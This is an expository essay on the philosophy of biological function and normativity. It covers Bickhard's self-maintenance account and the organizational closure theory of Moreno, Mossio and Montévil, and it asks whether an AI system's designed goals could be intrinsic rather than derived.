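# Intrinsic norms from self-maintenance, and whether an AI system's goals can be its own

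## What it means for a goal or norm to belong to a system

In the philosophy of biology, a function is what a part of a living thing is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat. The noise is useful to doctors, but only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it, but one that thumped without moving blood would be failing.

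Saying that something has failed assumes a norm, which in this debate means a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail, not a moral duty. A part malfunctions when it fails to do what it is still supposed to do. For example, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why a surgeon tries to get it pumping again.

In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran (2025) argues that talk of functions adds something to a plain description only if failure is possible. He compares the heart with a planet. An unstable orbit is not a failure on the planet's part, since it simply results from the laws of nature. But we can ask whether a heart pumps well or badly, as well as whether it pumps at all. If nothing could count as failure, "the function of the heart is to pump" would mean no more than "the heart pumps".

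A theory of function therefore faces two demands, which Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) set out in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* using the example of the heart. One concerns teleology, the explanation of a thing by its end or result. To say that the heart's function is to pump blood is partly to explain why hearts exist and have the structure they have. This seems odd, because pumping is an effect of the heart, and effects do not normally explain their causes. The oddity is easily resolved for artefacts. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer knew they would clear water. Hearts have no manufacturer, so a theory of function needs another way to explain how an effect can account for the thing that produces it.

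The other demand concerns normativity, or what the part ought to do. A heart pumps, but it also thumps, warms the chest slightly and adds to the body's weight. A theory must single out pumping as the standard for hearts, on better grounds than physiologists' interest in it. It should also distinguish a function from a lucky benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its 2026 revision, gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses though that is not their function.

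Robert Cummins rejects one of these demands, the demand for an account of malfunction. He proposed in 1975 that a part's function is simply its contribution to some capacity of the whole. The encyclopedia explains that, on his view, a heart with a hole in its inner wall that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks the function of circulating blood at that level, so it does not malfunction. The encyclopedia nonetheless describes the demands as canonical in the present debate, and the question of whether a norm can belong to a system hardly arises without them.

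The philosopher John Searle accepted that functions involve norms but held that these norms come from us. A function, in his view, is roughly a cause that serves a purpose, and purposes come from creatures with attitudes. We say that the heart is for pumping because we value life and survival. Searle (2006) argued in *Social Ontology* that if people cared above all about praising God, and believed that thumping sounds did this best, thumping would be the heart's function. Anyone who believes that living things have norms of their own needs to explain where those norms come from, if not from us.

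### The thermostat

A thermostat's goal belongs to the people who use it. The device measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point such as 20 degrees, and turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that goal-directed behaviour, in both animals and machines, is nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back". The thermostat has a goal by that definition, but somebody else chose the 20 degrees. If a fault leaves the room at 12, the householder will call for a repair, while a neighbour who wanted a wine cellar might be happy with the same device.

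Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) argue in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that whether a robot, car or coffee machine counts as broken depends on the designer's specifications, the social setting or what the user wants. The same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another, and examining the object won't show which purpose is the right one.

The debate distinguishes derived norms from intrinsic norms. A derived norm holds for a system only because some other agent made or uses it for a purpose. An intrinsic norm holds for a system because of what the system itself is and does. Everyone agrees that the thermostat's norm is derived. Searle denies that the heart's norm is intrinsic, while most of the philosophers in the following sections hold that it is.

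A norm can be derived and still be real. Kroes (2003) sets out Searle's account of this in *Screwdriver Philosophy*. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition don't depend on people, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it, make it or regard it as one. Even so, anyone who denies that it is a screwdriver is mistaken. Similarly, it can be a fact that the thermostat has failed, even though that fact depends on someone having wanted a warm room.

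Peter McLaughlin, another philosopher of biology, locates the dependence by tracing what each part's activity is good for. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, which is good for the owner, so the chain of benefits ends outside the machine. An elephant's heart circulates blood, which is good for the elephant, and the chain stops there. Nicholson (2013) uses the same example in *Organisms* and concludes that a machine has a function, as do its parts, but an organism has none even though its parts do, because the organism as a whole is not for anything.

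### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Writers on the subject use "intrinsic" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement about machines depends on which sense a writer has in mind.

- **Present:** the norm rests on properties that the system has now, whatever its past.
- **Unconferred:** the norm does not come from another agent's intentions.
- **Own-good:** meeting or missing the norm makes a difference to how things go for the system itself.

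The three senses are easy to confuse because all of them seem to hold at once in a healthy wild animal. Barandiaran and Egbert treat "intrinsic" and "non-derived" as the same thing, and describe such norms as independent of history and design and grounded in current organization, which combines the present sense with the unconferred sense. Nicholson describes a machine's end as coming from outside and serving someone else, which combines the unconferred sense with the own-good sense. When Mossio and colleagues write that an organism's activity has an "intrinsic relevance for the system itself", they mean that the organism's existence depends on the effects of that activity. They thus move from a present fact about the organism to something at stake for it.

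A goal can still belong to a system in one sense but not in another. The thermostat's set point is intrinsic in the sense that an engineer who knew nothing of the device's past could trace the circuit and work out that it will hold a room at 20 degrees. But a person put the set point there, and a cold room does not harm the thermostat.

The heart is a case of the opposite kind on one well-known view, which holds that its function is to pump because natural selection favoured ancestral hearts that pumped. Nobody intended this, so nobody conferred the norm. But the norm is not a present property of the heart. It depends on what other hearts did long ago, so two hearts exactly alike today could differ in function if their histories differed. Mossio and colleagues object that a statement about function would then give no information about the current organism.

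Organisms that people have altered illustrate the own-good sense. Nicholson concedes in a note that humans who domesticate or genetically modify organisms give them functions they would not have in nature. If plant breeders who want a larger harvest insert a gene that makes a crop resistant to a fungus, resisting the fungus becomes a standard that other agents have conferred. But resistance also keeps the plant alive, so the plant would still do better for having it even if the breeders lost all interest in the crop. The definition of a derived norm therefore needs the word "only", because a designer's purpose can explain how a capacity got into a system without being the sole reason why using it counts as success.

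### Rocks and bacteria

The plant example assumes that a plant has a good of its own and that a thermostat has none. To justify this assumption, defenders of intrinsic norms usually begin with physics and the different ways in which things last.

A rock lasts because chemical bonds hold it together. It would survive a century in a sealed, empty box, and destroying it requires added energy, such as a hammer blow. Barandiaran calls such things conservative structures. A growing bacterium in the same box would soon starve and eventually disintegrate. A bacterium lasts by taking in food, expelling waste and continually rebuilding its proteins and membrane from what it takes in.

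In physics, a system is at equilibrium when no net energy or matter flows through it and it has settled into a state it will not leave by itself, like a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature. A far-from-equilibrium system lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. Every active organism, including the bacterium, is such a system.

Such systems need not be alive. Mossio and colleagues give the example of a layer of liquid heated from below. At first the molecules move at random and the liquid looks uniform. Past a certain temperature, the layer divides into hexagonal cells, in each of which billions of molecules circulate together. When the heating stops, the cells disappear, although all the molecules remain.

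Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist who has worked on natural norms since the 1990s, argues in *The Interactivist Model* that the world consists of processes, so change is the default and stability needs explaining. If the world were made of stuff instead, stability would be the default and change would need a cause. A rock is stable because of the bonds that hold it together, while a bacterium is stable partly because of what it does.

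Many philosophers think a norm can belong to a system when the system's continued existence depends on what it does. A bacterium that stops taking in sugar will soon cease to exist, whereas nothing a rock does affects whether it will exist tomorrow. Hans Jonas, a philosopher whose work on metabolism underlies much of this literature, wrote that "to be" is an organism's intrinsic goal, since it continues to exist only by doing what it must to continue. A thermostat is like the rock in this respect. It needs current to run, but its existence doesn't depend on regulating the room, and someone could switch it off, leave it in a drawer for ten years and take out the same thermostat.

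"The bacterium will die without sugar" seems to describe only what is the case, and David Hume pointed out that no number of such statements seems to yield a conclusion about what ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert, drawing on Kant, reply that an organism's norm comes from what makes its existence possible, not from what it happens to be like. Whether that reply works is one of the main points of dispute.

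### The answers on offer, and the question about AI

Philosophers have given several answers to the question of where functions and norms come from.

- In organizational accounts, of which Bickhard on the one hand and Alvaro Moreno with Matteo Mossio on the other gave the best-known versions, norms come from a system's present self-maintaining organization, and the simplest case of self-maintenance is a candle flame that keeps itself hot enough to burn.
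- Enactive accounts, which grew up alongside these in theoretical biology and cognitive science, find norms in the way an organism regulates its exchanges with its surroundings so as to stay within its viability, the range of states in which it can continue to exist.
- Defenders of selected-effects accounts, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander among them, hold that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured its predecessors.
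- Searle holds that all functions depend on the attitudes of observers and users.

Artificial systems are a difficult case for all of these. Developers choose what an AI system's training rewards, and users tell it what to do, so its goals look like very complicated set points. Barandiaran and Egbert wrote in 2013 that the norms of artificial systems had always come from a designer, an observer or a user, but they qualified this with "thus far". Mossio and colleagues deferred the question of artefacts. In 2025 Barandiaran still held that an artefact's functions depend on the people around it, though he allowed in a footnote that artefacts might have intrinsic functions within a wider form of life that includes people and machines.

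Whether the goals that designers give an AI system can belong to the system, or must remain derived from the designers, depends partly on what "intrinsic" means. A goal might be a fact about the system's present internal state, as the set point is a fact about the thermostat. Training might even have produced the goal without any designer intending it. Neither fact would show that the system has anything at stake when it falls short of the goal. However, the example of the breeders and their crop makes it hard to argue that a goal must be derived merely because somebody put it there.

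## Bickhard: norms from systems that keep themselves going

Bickhard tries to derive standards of success and failure from the physical difference between a rock and a bacterium, without appealing to a designer, an observer or an evolutionary past. He begins with a candle flame, then turns to a bacterium, and ends with an account of how an animal, or possibly a machine, can be wrong about its surroundings.

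### The flame and the bacterium

A candle flame needs heat, fuel and oxygen, and Allen and Bickhard (2011) describe in *Normativity* how it supplies much of this for itself. Its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion. The heat also melts the wax, which rises through the wick, and then vaporizes it so that it can burn. Finally, the heat makes the air rise, which carries off waste gases and draws in oxygen. Bickhard calls such a system self-maintaining because its own activity helps provide the conditions for its existence.

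Other far-from-equilibrium systems depend on outside help. A chemical reaction in a vat, for example, may continue only because someone keeps pumping in fresh chemicals. The flame needs some help too, since it can't supply its own candle. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard (1993) calls it only partially self-maintaining.

Allen and Bickhard hold that anything which helps to keep itself going has "a normative stake" in whether it exists. On this view even a flame has a norm. Its stake is that what it does affects whether it continues to exist. They don't mean that the flame wants to keep burning, and they say that it need not be an agent.

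But a flame can only burn. If a draught cools it too much or the wax runs out, it has no other way to keep itself going, so it goes out.

Allen and Bickhard take an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which a bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles while it is heading towards less. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, which means that a system changes what it does as conditions change, so that it keeps maintaining itself. Such a system needs at least two ways of maintaining itself, and its surroundings must influence which one it uses.

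Biologists know this way of swimming best from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which moves by rotating several long filaments. When the filaments turn together, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new, largely random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope and found that a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. A cell typically swims about 20 micrometres, or ten times its own length, each second.

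The cell can't steer towards food, so it compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if it has risen, the cell delays its next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts closer. Bickhard's description is simplified, since a real cell tumbles whether it is heading towards the sugar or away from it. But he is still right that the cell behaves differently in different conditions, and that this helps to keep it fed.

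The ability to switch also widens the conditions in which a system can survive. In Bickhard's terms, a system is "adapted" to the range of conditions in which one of its self-maintaining processes works. If it has several such processes and switches between them correctly, it is "adaptive" across all their ranges combined.

Switching also makes a new kind of failure possible. A flame can fail only by going out, but a bacterium that keeps swimming away from sugar is failing well before it starves, because it is doing the wrong one of the two things it can do.

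### Which effects are functions

A flame melts wax, but it also casts shadows and leaves soot on the ceiling. Bickhard wants a rule that picks out the functions among such effects without relying on what an observer cares about. He also wants the rule to track something that makes a difference in the world. In his example, we can analyse what each part of a painting contributes to its beauty, but the contribution has no further consequences unless somebody looks at the painting and responds to it.

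His rule is that an effect of a pattern of activity is functional if it makes the pattern more likely to exist in the future, either because this instance lasts longer or because new instances arise. If X is the pattern and e is the effect, then e is functional when:

P(X exists later, given e) > P(X exists later, without e)

Melting wax passes this test, but casting shadows does not. Self-maintenance also makes a difference whether or not anybody is watching, since a fire that keeps itself going can spread.

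Bickhard applies the rule even to molecules that catalyse their own formation, though he thinks most such cases are trivial. Taken literally, the rule also seems to cover a popular recipe, because its good taste leads people to cook it again. But the recipe persists only because of what people want, and Bickhard hoped to avoid that kind of dependence.

*The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (Christensen and Bickhard, 2002) uses a narrower idea, the autonomous system. Wayne Christensen had independently developed a theory of such systems, and he and Bickhard combined their efforts. An autonomous system holds together as a whole and does at least part of the work of holding itself together. Recipes and rocks do no such work. Splitting a rock produces two smaller rocks, but splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually stops the processes that held it together, and it collapses into its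 chemical constituents.

Christensen and Bickhard contrast the cell with the howl of a public-address system, in which sound from the loudspeaker re-enters the microphone and comes out louder. The howl helps to sustain itself, but it depends almost entirely on the amplifier. A cell contains its own machinery for converting energy into useful forms and for responding to disturbances. They also count species and cities as autonomous, so even the narrower idea applies well beyond individual organisms.

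Whatever contributes to a system's autonomy is useful to that system, and they treat such contributions as the basic cases of serving a function. They trace the difference between function and dysfunction to the physical difference between being far from equilibrium and at equilibrium. A cell must keep working to last, so there is an asymmetry between its lasting and its decaying that doesn't exist between two possible orbits of a planet.

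This is the strongest part of Bickhard's case because it identifies a physical difference between a system's success and failure. That difference doesn't automatically make one outcome better than the other, and critics also suspect that defining norms by self-maintenance is circular. Christensen and Bickhard reply that holding together and doing work are separate physical conditions, and each can occur without the other.

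### The system before its parts

Most theories of function start with a part, such as the heart, and ask what it is supposed to do. Christensen and Bickhard start with the whole system, because an effect can be useful only to some system, and we need to identify that system before we can tell which effects are useful. The heart pumps blood and adds to the body's weight, but only the pumping contributes to the processes that keep the body going. Cummins also explained parts by what they contribute to a whole, but Christensen and Bickhard argue that he gave no principled way of choosing the whole, and so had no standard for success.

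They have a practical reason too: many functions don't belong neatly to one part. Circulation, for example, depends on the leg muscles as well as the heart. Walking normally helps push blood through the legs, so when people sit still for hours in a cramped aircraft seat, blood moves poorly there and clots can form. It would be odd to say that calf muscles are for pumping blood, but they do help with circulation. A theory that starts with the process of circulation can include this contribution without specifying what calf muscles are for.

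Their simplest model has three processes, A, B and C, which together keep a system in existence. Each process needs something from the other two, but these needs allow some variation. A can run as long as B stays within a certain range, which they call Bv, and C stays within another, Cv. Similar conditions hold for B and for C. The environment also has to cooperate, so each of a set of environmental conditions, E₁ to Eₙ, must stay within a range of its own. If b and c are the levels at which B and C are running, then A can run only while:

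b ∈ Bv, c ∈ Cv, and each of E₁ to Eₙ is within its range

Suppose A keeps running as long as B runs at between 60 and 140 per cent of its usual rate. If B falls to 80 per cent, it is unusually slow but nothing has gone wrong. If it falls to 50 per cent, A stops. C then lacks what it needs from A, and B soon lacks what it needs from both, so the system breaks down. The norm for B is to stay within the limits that let the other processes keep running. Someone could find those limits by experiment without knowing how the system arose or what anyone wanted from it.

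Christensen and Bickhard apply the model to heart activity, cell metabolism and movement. The heart pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells and removes their waste. The cells' metabolism powers the heart and the movements involved in breathing, eating and excreting. Those movements bring in the oxygen and food that metabolism uses and expel its waste. Heart activity and metabolism each stop if the other does.

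The model can also rank failures by how many other processes depend on the one that has failed. Heart failure is lethal because it stops metabolism, on which every other biological process depends, while mild short-sightedness directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement.

How much the short-sightedness matters depends on the animal's circumstances. A short-sighted monkey may find it harder to spot fruit or read the intentions of other monkeys, and its health and status may suffer. But if food is plentiful and it has high-ranking allies, it may come to no harm. It might fail to see a predator and die, or it might learn to rely on its hearing and the reactions of the group. According to Christensen and Bickhard, a theory based only on what natural selection favoured would count the bad eyes and the failed heart as equally dysfunctional.

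But their approach makes it harder to say what is wrong with the part itself. For them, the basic kind of dysfunction is an unmet need. When a heart stops, the cells no longer get the fluid they need. If a machine took over the pumping, the cells would get it again, but a surgeon would still say the heart had failed.

Christensen and Bickhard distinguish serving a function, which means actually making a contribution, from having one. They defer the question of what it takes to have a function, but allow that evolutionary history may be part of the answer. They also suggest that a part may have a function because other processes presuppose what it supplies. Explaining malfunction in the usual sense requires some such account of having a function, because a stopped heart can malfunction only if pumping is still its function.

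### How a system can be wrong

A bacterium that keeps swimming as sugar increases is, in effect, presupposing that doing so will help. If it meets saccharin instead, and saccharin affects its receptors as sugar would, it will swim towards the highest concentration and find nothing it can use. Swimming on was wrong because the surroundings were not as the action presupposed.

Bickhard thinks representation begins here, because there is now content about the environment that can be true or false. The bacterium represents something like "continuing to swim will work here". It doesn't represent sugar as such, which is how we describe the situation from outside.

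Bickhard builds a fuller account out of parts that don't themselves represent anything. A system might interact with its surroundings and end up in one of two internal states, 1 or 2. This sorts environments into two groups, according to the state they produce. But the system gets no information from this sorting about what the environments in each group have in common. Similarly, a camera's image corresponds to the scene it photographs, but nobody thinks the image represents anything to the camera.

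Bickhard then adds a goal, which he defines as a switch that keeps sending the system back to act until some internal condition holds. A thermostat has a goal in this minimal sense. He can't define a goal as a mental picture of the desired result, because that would assume what he wants to explain.

The last step connects the sorting to the goal. In state 1 the system tries one strategy, which Bickhard labels S120, and in state 2 it tries another, S137. The connection between state 1 and S120 amounts to a prediction that S120 will work in environments of the first kind. If the system tries S120 and doesn't reach any of the internal states in which the strategy should end, the prediction was false. This failure is a condition inside the system, so it can trigger another attempt or learning.

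Bickhard thinks this solves a problem with other theories of representation. Many of them hold that a state in a frog's brain represents whatever it regularly corresponds to, such as a fly. But only someone who can observe both the brain and the fly can check whether they match. The frog can't do this, so it's hard to see how the theory could explain the frog's ability to discover its own mistakes.

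Allen and Bickhard reply by distinguishing success and failure from truth and falsity. A frog may have several actions open to it at once, such as flicking its tongue at a fly or a worm, or jumping into the water to escape a predator. Each possibility presupposes something about the surroundings, which may be true or false. If the frog flicks its tongue at a drifting seed, the presupposition that there was something to eat is false. The frog can find this out by registering that the action failed, without comparing its brain with the seed.

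The bacterium seems to be a more limited case. Allen and Bickhard describe its swimming as a triggered response, and they don't introduce success and failure that an organism can use as feedback until they discuss the frog. The bacterium in saccharin can therefore be wrong without being able to discover it. Allen and Bickhard also claim that no other published model explains how an organism can detect its own errors, but their paper is a short commentary that doesn't examine the alternatives in enough detail to show this.

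Describing a goal as a switch doesn't explain why missing the goal is a failure, because a switch that doesn't reach one position is simply in another. Self-maintenance has to supply the explanation. Bickhard can say that a frog fails when it misses a goal because the frog's strategies help keep it alive. But engineers could build the same arrangement of switches into a machine that didn't need them to keep existing.

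### What machines lack

Bickhard's 1993 objection to computers concerned how symbols get their meaning. In Morse code, three dots get their meaning from the letter S, which the people who use the code already know. One code can get its meaning from another, but this has to stop somewhere, and the symbols at the lowest level would have nothing to get their meaning from.

Bickhard argues that the symbols in a computer have borrowed meanings too. Designers and users know what the symbols stand for, but the system doesn't know that they stand for anything. In his 1998 paper *Levels of Representationality*, he describes the intentionality (aboutness) of a chess-playing machine as derivative, like that of a written text, and contrasts both with the intentionality of animals.

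Adding sensors alone doesn't solve the problem, because a computer with a camera still has only correspondences between its internal states and the world. Bickhard says the same of the neural networks of the time, which sorted their inputs but did not act on anything.

Bickhard thought that people could build a machine with representations of its own, given the right arrangement of switches, goals and strategies, and that such an arrangement was no more mysterious in a machine than in a nervous system. He ruled out representation in a passive system, one that takes in information but does not interact with anything. He wrote that AI must be "a branch of robotics" if it aims to create systems that really know things.

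How much this excludes depends on what counts as interacting with an environment. Bickhard treats the rest of the body as part of the central nervous system's environment, so a brain's sensitivity to blood sugar counts as sensitivity to its environment. He also explains knowledge of numbers by proposing that one level of a mind interacts with the level below it. On this broad view, a program that acts on other software and responds to the results would seem to qualify even without a body, although his reference to robotics suggests he had physical machines in mind.

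Bickhard has since put more weight on self-maintenance. Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, based on an interview, quotes him saying that robots "as we currently conceive them, aren't far from equilibrium". He explains that a robot has a charged battery and moves closer to equilibrium as the battery runs down. He adds that computers and robots will never be able to maintain themselves. Emerj, a technology website, similarly describes his view that a computer has no stake in its existence and just does whatever it is going to do.

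Bickhard's point about the battery is probably that a robot's body doesn't depend on a flow of energy to stay intact. A robot with a flat battery will work again once somebody charges it, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart. He can't mean that everything in a robot is already at equilibrium, because a charged battery is not, which is why it can power anything.

The interview sounds more pessimistic than the 1993 paper. The word "never" rules out the different kind of robot that "as we currently conceive them" allows. An interview is a poor basis for deciding which he meant, and the paper contains his argument. Still, the interview fits his account of function better than the paper's optimistic conclusion does. If functions are contributions to a system's continued existence, a machine that can act and detect its failures has functions only if its existence depends on what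 it does.

Some robots can find their own charging stations. Whether such a robot maintains itself in Bickhard's sense depends on what we take the system to be. The metal body survives a flat battery, so charging isn't necessary for its existence. But if the system is the activity in that body, it stops when the power runs out. Bickhard can't easily dismiss the second description, because he holds that the world consists of processes, and he compares minds to flames, which exist only while the burning continues.

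## Moreno and Mossio: functions as parts that maintain one another

Christensen and Bickhard explained what it takes for a process to serve a function, but put off the question of what it takes for a part to have one. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Cristian Saborido took up that question in 2009. They agree with Bickhard that functions depend on a system keeping itself in existence, but they think nobody had defined this idea precisely enough. They suspect this is partly why philosophers of biology had paid it so little attention.

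Their definition refers to a system's organization, which means the way its parts and processes depend on one another. A cell continually replaces its proteins, but its organization can stay the same. A type of part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **C1:** the part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
- **C2:** the organization exerts constraints that help to produce and maintain the part.
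- **C3:** the system is organizationally differentiated, which means that it makes several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A constraint is a structure that channels a process and comes through it unchanged, as a pipe channels water.

The heart meets C1 because pumping blood carries nutrients to the cells, removes their waste and keeps the body's temperature and acidity steady. It meets C2 because the body built the heart and maintains it. The body also makes lungs, kidneys and many other structures that help it in other ways, so the body is differentiated, as C3 requires.

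The first two conditions together form a circle, which Mossio and colleagues call closure. The heart keeps the body going, which in turn keeps the heart going. They use this circle to meet both demands on a theory of function. We can say that the heart is there because it pumps, since without the pumping the body would die and the heart with it. The heart must also pump for the arrangement to last, which gives a standard for judging the heart.

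In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Selected-effects accounts explain why a heart is there by what ancestral hearts did. Mossio and colleagues apply Wright's idea within a single lifetime, since a heart still exists today partly because it pumped yesterday.

However, this does more to explain why a heart persists than why it formed. An embryo's heart starts to form before it has pumped any blood. Mossio and colleagues could appeal to the pumping of the parents' hearts, but their explanation would then depend on earlier generations, as the selected-effects explanation does.

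### Why flames and oxygen have no functions

A candle flame also involves a circle, since its heat keeps it burning. On the 2009 account, this is enough for a norm. But Mossio and colleagues deny that anything in a flame has a function, because a flame isn't differentiated. It contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to one overall pattern, and that pattern maintains the conditions for burning.

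C3 requires a system to make several structures, so that we can ask what each of them contributes. A flame does several things, such as melting wax and drawing in air, and Bickhard's rule counts melting wax as functional. But these are all effects of one structure, so the flame does not meet C3.

Mossio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chemical example. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction, and in this example the reaction makes more copies of the catalyst. The collection of molecules maintains itself, but every molecule does the same job, so it makes no sense to ask about the function of any one of them. If some of the catalysts then start making a different molecule, which forms a membrane around the collection and keeps the raw materials concentrated inside, the catalysts and the membrane contribute to maintaining the collection in different ways, and both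 have functions.

Oxygen fails a different condition, C2, because the body doesn't make it. It does help to maintain the body, and the body is differentiated. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional, and also give food and gravity as examples. They allow us to ask what oxygen is for in an organism, because it contributes something there. But that contribution doesn't explain why oxygen exists, the way the heart's pumping helps to explain why the heart exists.

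Whether something has a function therefore does not depend on how badly the organism needs it. Eyes have a function and oxygen does not, even though people can live for decades without sight and die within minutes without oxygen.

By the same reasoning, a pacemaker seems to be useful to a patient without having a function in the patient's body, because a factory made it and the body can't repair it. A transplanted heart is harder to classify, because one body made it and another maintains it. Applying the definition to types of part helps here, since human bodies make hearts, even if this body didn't make this one. Types also matter when a heart stops. That heart no longer meets C1, but it belongs to a type that does, so Mossio and colleagues can call it dysfunctional.

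### Noses and spectacles

Mossio and colleagues argue that eyes contribute to maintaining the organization even though people can survive without them, because a human being can stay alive in more than one way. They call each way a regime of self-maintenance, a specific organization that a member of a class can adopt without dying or ceasing to belong to the class. A sighted person finds food and avoids traffic by looking, and eyes are indispensable to that regime. A person who goes blind can survive, but has to reorganize these activities around hearing, touch and other people's help.

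Pumping blood is different because every human regime of self-maintenance requires it, even when a machine does the pumping for a while.

Regimes also provide a way to rank the functions of a single part. Its primary function is what it contributes in the more basic regime, and a secondary function is one it has only in a more complex regime. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air. In a society that makes spectacles, holding them up can be a secondary function, because seeing clearly helps keep the wearer alive, and the wearer's body maintains the nose. Mossio and colleagues also say that the sound of the heart might acquire a secondary function where doctors use it for diagnosis.

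Many philosophers would regard this as a mistake, since they treat the nose's support of spectacles as a standard example of a benefit that isn't a function. Mossio and colleagues keep part of that intuition by ranking this benefit below warming the air. They also expect primary functions to coincide in most cases with the effects that natural selection favoured, because the simpler regime is usually older. Noses, for example, warmed air long before anyone made spectacles. But the definition doesn't require this match, which can fail when a part has recently become useful in a new way or has stopped doing what it evolved to do.

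The ranking depends on how we describe the class of systems and its environment. If the class is "people who could not survive without glasses", holding up glasses belongs to the most basic regime. Mossio and colleagues accept that the distinction depends on context but deny that it is arbitrary, since the facts determine it once someone has specified the environment. This is reasonable, but someone still has to specify the class and the environment, and the account was supposed to identify functions without relying on anyone's interests.

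### Constraints and time scales

The 2009 definition relies heavily on the term "constraint", which only the later version defines precisely. The later version draws on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's observation that energy does useful work only when a constraint channels it. Hot gas in an engine pushes a piston because the cylinder stops the gas from expanding in every direction. A factory made the cylinder, but a cell uses the work its constraints make possible to build those same constraints.

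Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define a constraint relative to a process and a time scale. Suppose that A turns into B. A structure K is a constraint on this process at time scale τ when:

1. at τ, the way A turns into B is different with K than it is without K; and
2. at τ, the features of K that make this difference stay the same.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. Oxygen travels through them to reach places close to every cell, instead of spreading slowly through the body by diffusion. The vessels keep their shape while the blood makes one trip around the body, although new ones may grow over a longer period.

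An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, which might otherwise take centuries. It changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecules, but returns to its original state when it releases the product. It is therefore a constraint at the timescale of the whole reaction, but not at the timescale of the steps within the reaction or of the weeks over which the enzyme may fall apart. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, is not a constraint on the reactions it powers, because they consume it.

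Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets the second condition even though it gives energy to the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, and each beat uses some of them up. The constraint is the heart's architecture: the shape of its chambers, the fibres that turn chemical energy into force, and the tissue that carries the electrical signal. A beat leaves all of these nearly unchanged.

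One constraint, K₁, depends on another, K₂, when K₂ channels a process that produces the features K₁ needs to work as a constraint. For example, a ribosome, a structure in the cell, links amino acids into a protein by following instructions carried by a molecule of messenger RNA. The ribosome and the messenger RNA survive the process, so if the protein is an enzyme, it depends on both of them.

A dependence is direct if no later process in the sequence contributes to the same feature. In animal and plant cells, other proteins may help a new enzyme fold after a ribosome has made it. The enzyme's shape then depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA. The number of copies of the enzyme still depends directly on the messenger RNA.

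Montévil and Mossio can now define closure. A set of constraints is closed when:

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set;
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends, directly or indirectly, on each; and
3. the set can't be divided into two sets that are each closed.

Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence to exclude looser kinds of mutual help. In their example, some members of a group hunt and others cook. Everybody benefits from the hunting only after the cooks have prepared the food, so the dependence on the hunters is indirect. The group therefore isn't a single closed system the way each person's body is. Montévil and Mossio admit that they don't justify this requirement theoretically. They suggest only that an organism's complexity calls for close control over each of its parts.

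The new definition also seems to make C3 unnecessary, because a closed set must contain at least two constraints that do different things, so a flame with only one overall pattern doesn't qualify. Bich's *Biological Organization* (2024) still keeps differentiation in an updated list of four conditions, adding the requirement that the system as a whole realize closure of constraints.

The water cycle, in which rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea and the sea feeds the clouds, lacks closure for a different reason. Each stage turns into the next, and none channels a process while staying the same. Montévil and Mossio therefore regard it as a cycle of processes and not a closure of constraints.

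### Three constraints in a cell

A simplified bacterium shows how the definitions fit together. An enzyme makes the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane, a ribosome makes the enzyme, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of new ribosomes close enough together to assemble. The times below are round figures for illustration, and real times vary widely.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time for one round | What the process helps to build |
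|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Making a membrane molecule | 0.1 seconds | Membrane |
| Ribosome | Linking amino acids into a protein | 20 seconds | Enzyme |
| Membrane | Bringing ribosome parts together | 2 minutes | Ribosome |

Suppose that half the copies of the enzyme break down every ten hours. The fraction left after t hours is then:

fraction left = (1/2)^(t/10)

During a single reaction, which takes a tenth of a second, only about two in a million copies of the enzyme break down. The enzyme stays the same at that timescale, so it counts as a constraint. But if the cell made no more, fewer than one copy in a thousand would be left after 100 hours. Over several days, then, the enzyme is also a product that the cell has to keep replacing.

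The graph is a triangle with one of the three constraints at each corner and an arrow from each constraint to the one it helps to build. The arrows run from the ribosome to the enzyme, from the enzyme to the membrane, and from the membrane back to the ribosome. The set is closed because each corner has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out, and removing any corner breaks the loop.

Montévil and Mossio point out that a closed set must combine slow and fast dependence, and the triangle shows why. The enzyme completes a reaction in 0.1 seconds and depends on a ribosome that takes 20 seconds to do its work. The ribosome depends on a membrane that does its work over 2 minutes. The enzyme and the ribosome each depend on a slower constraint, so to close the loop, the membrane must depend on a faster one, the enzyme. One copy of the enzyme can complete 1,200 reactions in 2 minutes, which gives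 the membrane a steady supply of new molecules.

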